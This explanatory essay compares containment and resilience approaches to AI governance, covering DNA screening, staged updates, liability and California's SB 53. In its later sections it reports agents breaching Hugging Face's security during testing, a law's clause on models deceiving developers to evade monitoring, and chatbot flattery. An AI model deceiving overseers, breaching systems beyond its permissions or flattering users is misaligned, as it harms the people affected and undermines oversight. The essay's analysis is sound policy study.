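The amount of surveillance needed depends on what the authorities have to watch. DNA screening checks orders placed with a limited number of suppliers, and chip controls track a product that only a few companies make. Neither requires officials to read private messages. But if a dangerous model ran on an ordinary laptop, or a home synthesiser needed no outside supplies, enforcement would mean watching almost everyone. Bostrom considered surveillance on that scale as a response to his vulnerable world hypothesis. Containment therefore restricts liberty least while a technology is still scarce, which strengthens the case for acting early and weakens the case for trying to contain technologies that have already spread.

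Restrictions also deprive legitimate users of benefits. Suppose DNA suppliers receive a million orders a year and wrongly flag 1 percent of them. Investigating those 10,000 harmless orders, at an hour each, would take about six full-time employees. The industry can easily afford that, but a scientist whose order is delayed by a month may lose far more than an hour. Limits on a general-purpose model could deprive users of much more, because it has so many uses and nobody can list the benefits that restricted users would have found. Astra's restrictions seem easier to justify than requiring a licence to use AI at all, since they affect one function and make exceptions for some defenders.

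Limiting access also means fewer people looking for faults. If each of 1,000 outsiders has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, somebody will almost certainly find it. With 50 vetted testers of the same ability, the chance falls to 39 percent. If each vetted tester instead has a 5 percent chance, the group's chance rises to 92 percent. A company can make up for much of the loss by choosing skilled testers, provided they don't all have the same training and overlook the same flaw. Vetted testers are less useful for finding harms like ChatGPT's flattery, which depend on how ordinary people use a product.

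### Whether containment is feasible

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of Suleyman's proposals naive. They argue that making AI safe worldwide is more like ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal and every measure has side effects, than like landing on the moon, which was a hard engineering problem with an agreed goal. They also ask which nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Worley thinks most of Suleyman's ten steps are unachievable because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need. He adds that Suleyman undermines his own case by conceding that past efforts to contain technologies have mostly failed, such as the Ottoman Empire's attempt to ban printing in Arabic.

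Ottoman printing is a poor comparison for the narrower proposals. A press was useful to almost anyone who could read, and printers elsewhere had good reason to keep working. Very few people have a legitimate need for the DNA of a dangerous virus, and suppliers can vet the people who order it. Eight decades after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although non-proliferation treaties have not stopped every state that wanted them. The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of CFCs once substitutes were available. Containment has worked best where governments could control a scarce input or a small number of producers, and where most users had alternatives.

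Advanced AI only partly meets these conditions. Its chips are scarce and few companies can train the leading models, but weights are easy to copy and the companies and their governments are competing with one another. Khooshabeh and Underwood conclude that no state can contain such technologies alone, so states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. That would be difficult, but one alternative is limited agreements about particular dangers. Mitcham and Fuchs concede that Suleyman's proposals on regulation and treaties are not all far-fetched, and cite early moves by the European Parliament and the US Congress.

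DNA screening gives both sides some support. A narrow control with industry backing and an identifiable checkpoint has become enforceable, at least for federally funded American scientists. But that took 24 years from the synthesis of poliovirus, and the policy still doesn't cover private buyers. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND treats access limits as one of several layers, alongside ingredient screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. If three layers each stopped 80 percent of attempts independently, fewer than 1 percent would get through. But if all three relied on the same list of dangerous sequences, a new design missing from the list could pass them all. Gronvall would therefore also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether it came from an attacker, a laboratory accident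 or nature.

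## Governance by detection, repair and resilience

Vaccines and prepared hospitals would still help if limits on access failed. People who favour resilience want much more of AI policy to work this way. They argue that nobody can stop a useful technology from spreading for long, and that most of its benefit comes from its spread, so governments should concentrate on making failures small, visible and repairable.

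### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for governing AI through resilience, which they define as taking steps in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Precaution instead blocks an activity until it looks safe, and liability applies only after someone has suffered harm.

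Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong in the places that attackers target rather than in the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal phishing for passwords. Refusing it would frustrate honest marketers, and the criminal could split the job into steps that each look innocent. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing regardless of who wrote the message.

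They also think that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile. More products would then depend on the same models, so one flaw could expose all of them, much as shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A policy that relies on keeping model weights secret could also fail after a single theft.

Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), draws on the history of software. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Software companies reduced the threat from worms by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and distributing fixes faster, without restricting who could own a computer. Narayanan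 and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. The precedent is good evidence that societies can recover from damage on that scale, but it offers little evidence about attacks that kill many people.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to look for such measures. They take a dangerous capability and its spread as given and ask where society could still interrupt the harm through avoidance, defence or remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example by hiding the staff contact details that a phisher needs. Defence stops the attempt from succeeding, as an email filter does. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as backup power does for a hospital after an attack on the electricity grid. Society then has to check whether the response worked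 and start again with the risks that remain. This can be very slow, and Bernardi and colleagues note that effective measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

Most of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would be useful however AI develops. The others, such as publishing model weights and having several competing regulators, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could stop only later releases of model weights, since nobody can recall those that are already public.

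### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She accepts that the danger is real. But she objects that terrorists need only a model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid, rather than the best model in the world, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk every year. Inspectors would have begun by watching a few enrichment plants and ended by watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

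She would instead treat the time before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", in which people who know what is coming can prepare for it. A simple formula shows what the buffer has to achieve:

months without protection = D − (F + L)

Here D is how long the defences take to build, F is how far ahead forecasters predict the capability, and L is the lag between the first model that has it and a widely available equivalent. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, forecasters give 6 months' warning and the lag is 4 months. If work starts at the warning, the hospitals are exposed for 8 months. Restricting access for 4 more months, getting 4 more months of warning or finishing the work 4 months sooner would each halve that exposure. If the hospitals wait until the capability is public, they are exposed for the full 18 months, however long the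 lag was.

Toner suggests preparations such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, working on a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. The Boston laboratory trial later that year found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time, so her warning may have been early. An early warning can waste some money on preparations, but that is less harmful than leaving people exposed by warning too late.

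Toner's position is closer to containment than her title suggests. She supports temporary limits that lengthen the buffer, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that well-run tests before release could give defenders time. The disagreement is mostly about limits that governments would try to keep in place indefinitely.

### Which remedy fits which failure

"Resilience" covers many measures, each of which works against only some kinds of failure. Routine testing of laboratory staff, for example, makes an accident less likely to become an outbreak but would do nothing about a faulty software update.

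| Problem | Remedy | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Incident reports and outside audits | Aviation |
| Common dependence | Staged updates and rollback | Web browsers and security software |
| Monoculture | Several different suppliers | Aircraft flight controls |
| Late discovery | Monitoring after release | Medicines |
| Careless use | Liability | Cars and nuclear power |

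Incident reports help when other companies can learn from one company's failure. Aviation's record suggests that they work best when people can report near misses without fear and investigators publish the cause. Audits are useful for failures that a company has not noticed or would rather not report. But Kroll and colleagues warn that auditing only the model can become a ritual that nobody has shown to reduce accidents, because safety depends on the whole organisation around it. A medical model might pass every test and still do harm in a hospital where tired staff accept whatever it suggests, so an auditor would also have to observe the staff.

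In a staged update, a supplier sends the new version to a few users first and waits to see whether it causes problems before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its customers' computers in July 2024, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That fault was easy to catch because it crashed nearly every machine that received it. A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in a first group of 1,000. When an update repairs a security flaw, staging also leaves the last users to receive it exposed while attackers study the repair.

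Rolling back to a previous version is possible only if someone has kept that version and has a way to install it. OpenAI had both for GPT-4o. CrowdStrike could not send its correction to most of the crashed computers, and polio officials could no longer get enough of the old vaccine.

Using several suppliers limits how many people a shared fault can reach. Suppose the 100 hospitals that relied on one supplier now split equally among four, each failing independently on 1 percent of days. An average of one hospital is still down per day, and outages occur on 3.9 percent of days instead of 1 percent. But an outage usually closes only 25 hospitals, so ambulances can go to the others. All 100 would close together on only one day in 100 million.

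That arrangement protects the region, but a hospital that wants to protect itself needs a second system of its own. The Airbus A320 takes this approach, with two kinds of flight-control computer that have different processors and separately written programs. The benefit may be smaller with AI models, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Monitoring after release is most developed in medicine. British doctors have used "yellow cards" to report suspected side effects since 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. In a 2006 review of studies from several countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that such systems typically missed about 94 percent of adverse reactions. A few reports may still be enough to reveal a rare injury, but they are much worse at revealing an increase in a common one. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years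 before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors see heart attacks every day, so confirming the increase required a comparison with patients on a placebo.

An AI company could make a similar comparison by giving a new feature to randomly chosen users, then following both them and a group without it for a year. This would be a good way to look for growing dependence on a flattering chatbot, which the three-day reaction to GPT-4o could not have revealed. The company would have to start before everyone has the feature, while there is still a group to compare against.

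Liability makes carelessness expensive. A company that thinks only of money will take a precaution if

cost of precaution < q × reduction in risk × damages

where q is the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and win. Suppose a check costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The check saves society $100,000 on average, so it is worth having. But if victims succeed only 40 percent of the time, it saves the company just $40,000, and the company skips it.

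Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can usually trace a car crash to a defect, but researchers still dispute what harm social media does. Liability should therefore work better for an AI system that drives a car than for one that gives personal advice. Liability also deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Since 1957, the United States has addressed this problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance, while capping the total they must pay. The cap made private investment possible, but it also means that liability covers only part of the damage from the worst accidents.

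### What the law requires of AI companies

California has the most detailed American law on AI incidents now in force, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found from using their own models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

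The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires actual harm. It includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. The main exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but this counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

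Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The breach killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, but it was the kind of early, fairly small accident from which other companies could learn.

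The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach a week after the attack ended, and the incidents in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, particularly for attempts to get past another organisation's security.

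Outsiders will learn little from the reports that companies do send. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary without names. An engineer at another company needs to know the technical cause of a failure, which a summary of totals would not include. Secrecy may still encourage companies to be frank, as anonymity does for pilots.

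The penalties are also light. The maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

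Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, although that leaves more than a year without required audits.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reportable incidents than California's law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, and so is serious damage to property or the environment. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have a similar duty to report to national authorities. But amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so in practice this duty mostly won't apply until then. The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it covers only harm that has happened. The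 Act also doesn't require a yearly outside audit of general-purpose models.

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though a company that breaks its promise may suffer embarrassment.

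### Why rules on single models miss the effects of wide use

California's law identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this approach is becoming less effective because a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. A user can let a model use more computing power on each answer, connect it to tools and other models, or give it restricted data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with tools such as a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Developers can't test every such combination before release.

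Wide use adds effects, such as monoculture, that no test of a single copy can detect. If many agents trade in the same market, each may respond sensibly to the others' sales, yet together they may cause a crash. The Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, is a real example of a group effect.

Goemans and colleagues would therefore add rules for companies as a whole, for products built on models, for interactions between agents and perhaps for cloud computing providers. For instance, an agent might carry an identifying code so that investigators could trace what it did. Goemans and colleagues see resilience as a further layer for the harms these rules fail to prevent.

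Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. On this view, Big Sleep worked because it used one of the best models available, so testing the best models may remain the most effective check. They reply that as cheap models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level by adding tools, even if a few companies still own the most capable systems. Many of them work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome rules that share responsibility with its customers, but they want the new rules to supplement those on models, not replace them. The proposals are at an early stage. Goemans and colleagues admit that monitoring cloud customers may be impossible for legal and commercial reasons, and that researchers can barely measure the current effects of wide use, let alone forecast them.

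Under SB 53, for example, a catastrophe must come from a single incident, so a model that slightly harmed each of 100 million people would never reach the threshold, however large the total harm. Leaded petrol caused this kind of widespread harm.

### Harms too fast or too large to repair

Repair cannot bring back people who have died, and some harms may grow faster than anyone can respond. Suppose an engineered virus has infected 100 people when doctors notice it, and cases double every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, there would be more than 100 million cases after 60 days, or 20 doublings. Even the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed exceptionally quickly, came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic code was published.

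Kolt and colleagues add that regulators who wait for better evidence may get it too late to act on it. Closing borders may stop a disease in its first weeks, when officials know least about it, but achieve little once it has spread widely. They therefore want regulators to have the power and money to intervene early. Bernardi and colleagues likewise concede that if AI put many people out of work at once, the resulting political instability could be harder to repair than the initial job losses.

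Defenders of resilience reply that many of their measures work before a disaster or slow it down. If clean indoor air and stockpiled masks lengthened the virus's doubling time from three days to six, infections would double only ten times in 60 days and reach about 100,000 people. That would still be terrible, but hospitals and vaccine makers would have a chance to respond. Defenders also argue that containment fails in the same emergencies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to a dam that could break if a technical advance suddenly made dangerous models cheap to train, leaving a society that had relied on restrictions with no other protection. This is a strong reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but it does not show that resilience alone would be enough.

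The two sides also disagree about how much time there will be. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly in consequential work because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. On this view, a system with dangerous goals would probably reveal them early, and Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from such a system a speculative risk. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and expects a profound jump in its capabilities. The Hugging Face breach gives some support to each side. Early testing revealed dangerous behaviour while the damage was still small, but the test itself caused the damage, before any customer had decided to trust the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor now acknowledge that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for cautious organisations to adopt it.

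Toner makes a more limited case for resilience. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than humans.

Having enough time does not guarantee that the work gets done. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. They doubt that the US government is currently good at this. In the hospital example, the 18 months begin only when the hospitals have the money to replace their equipment.
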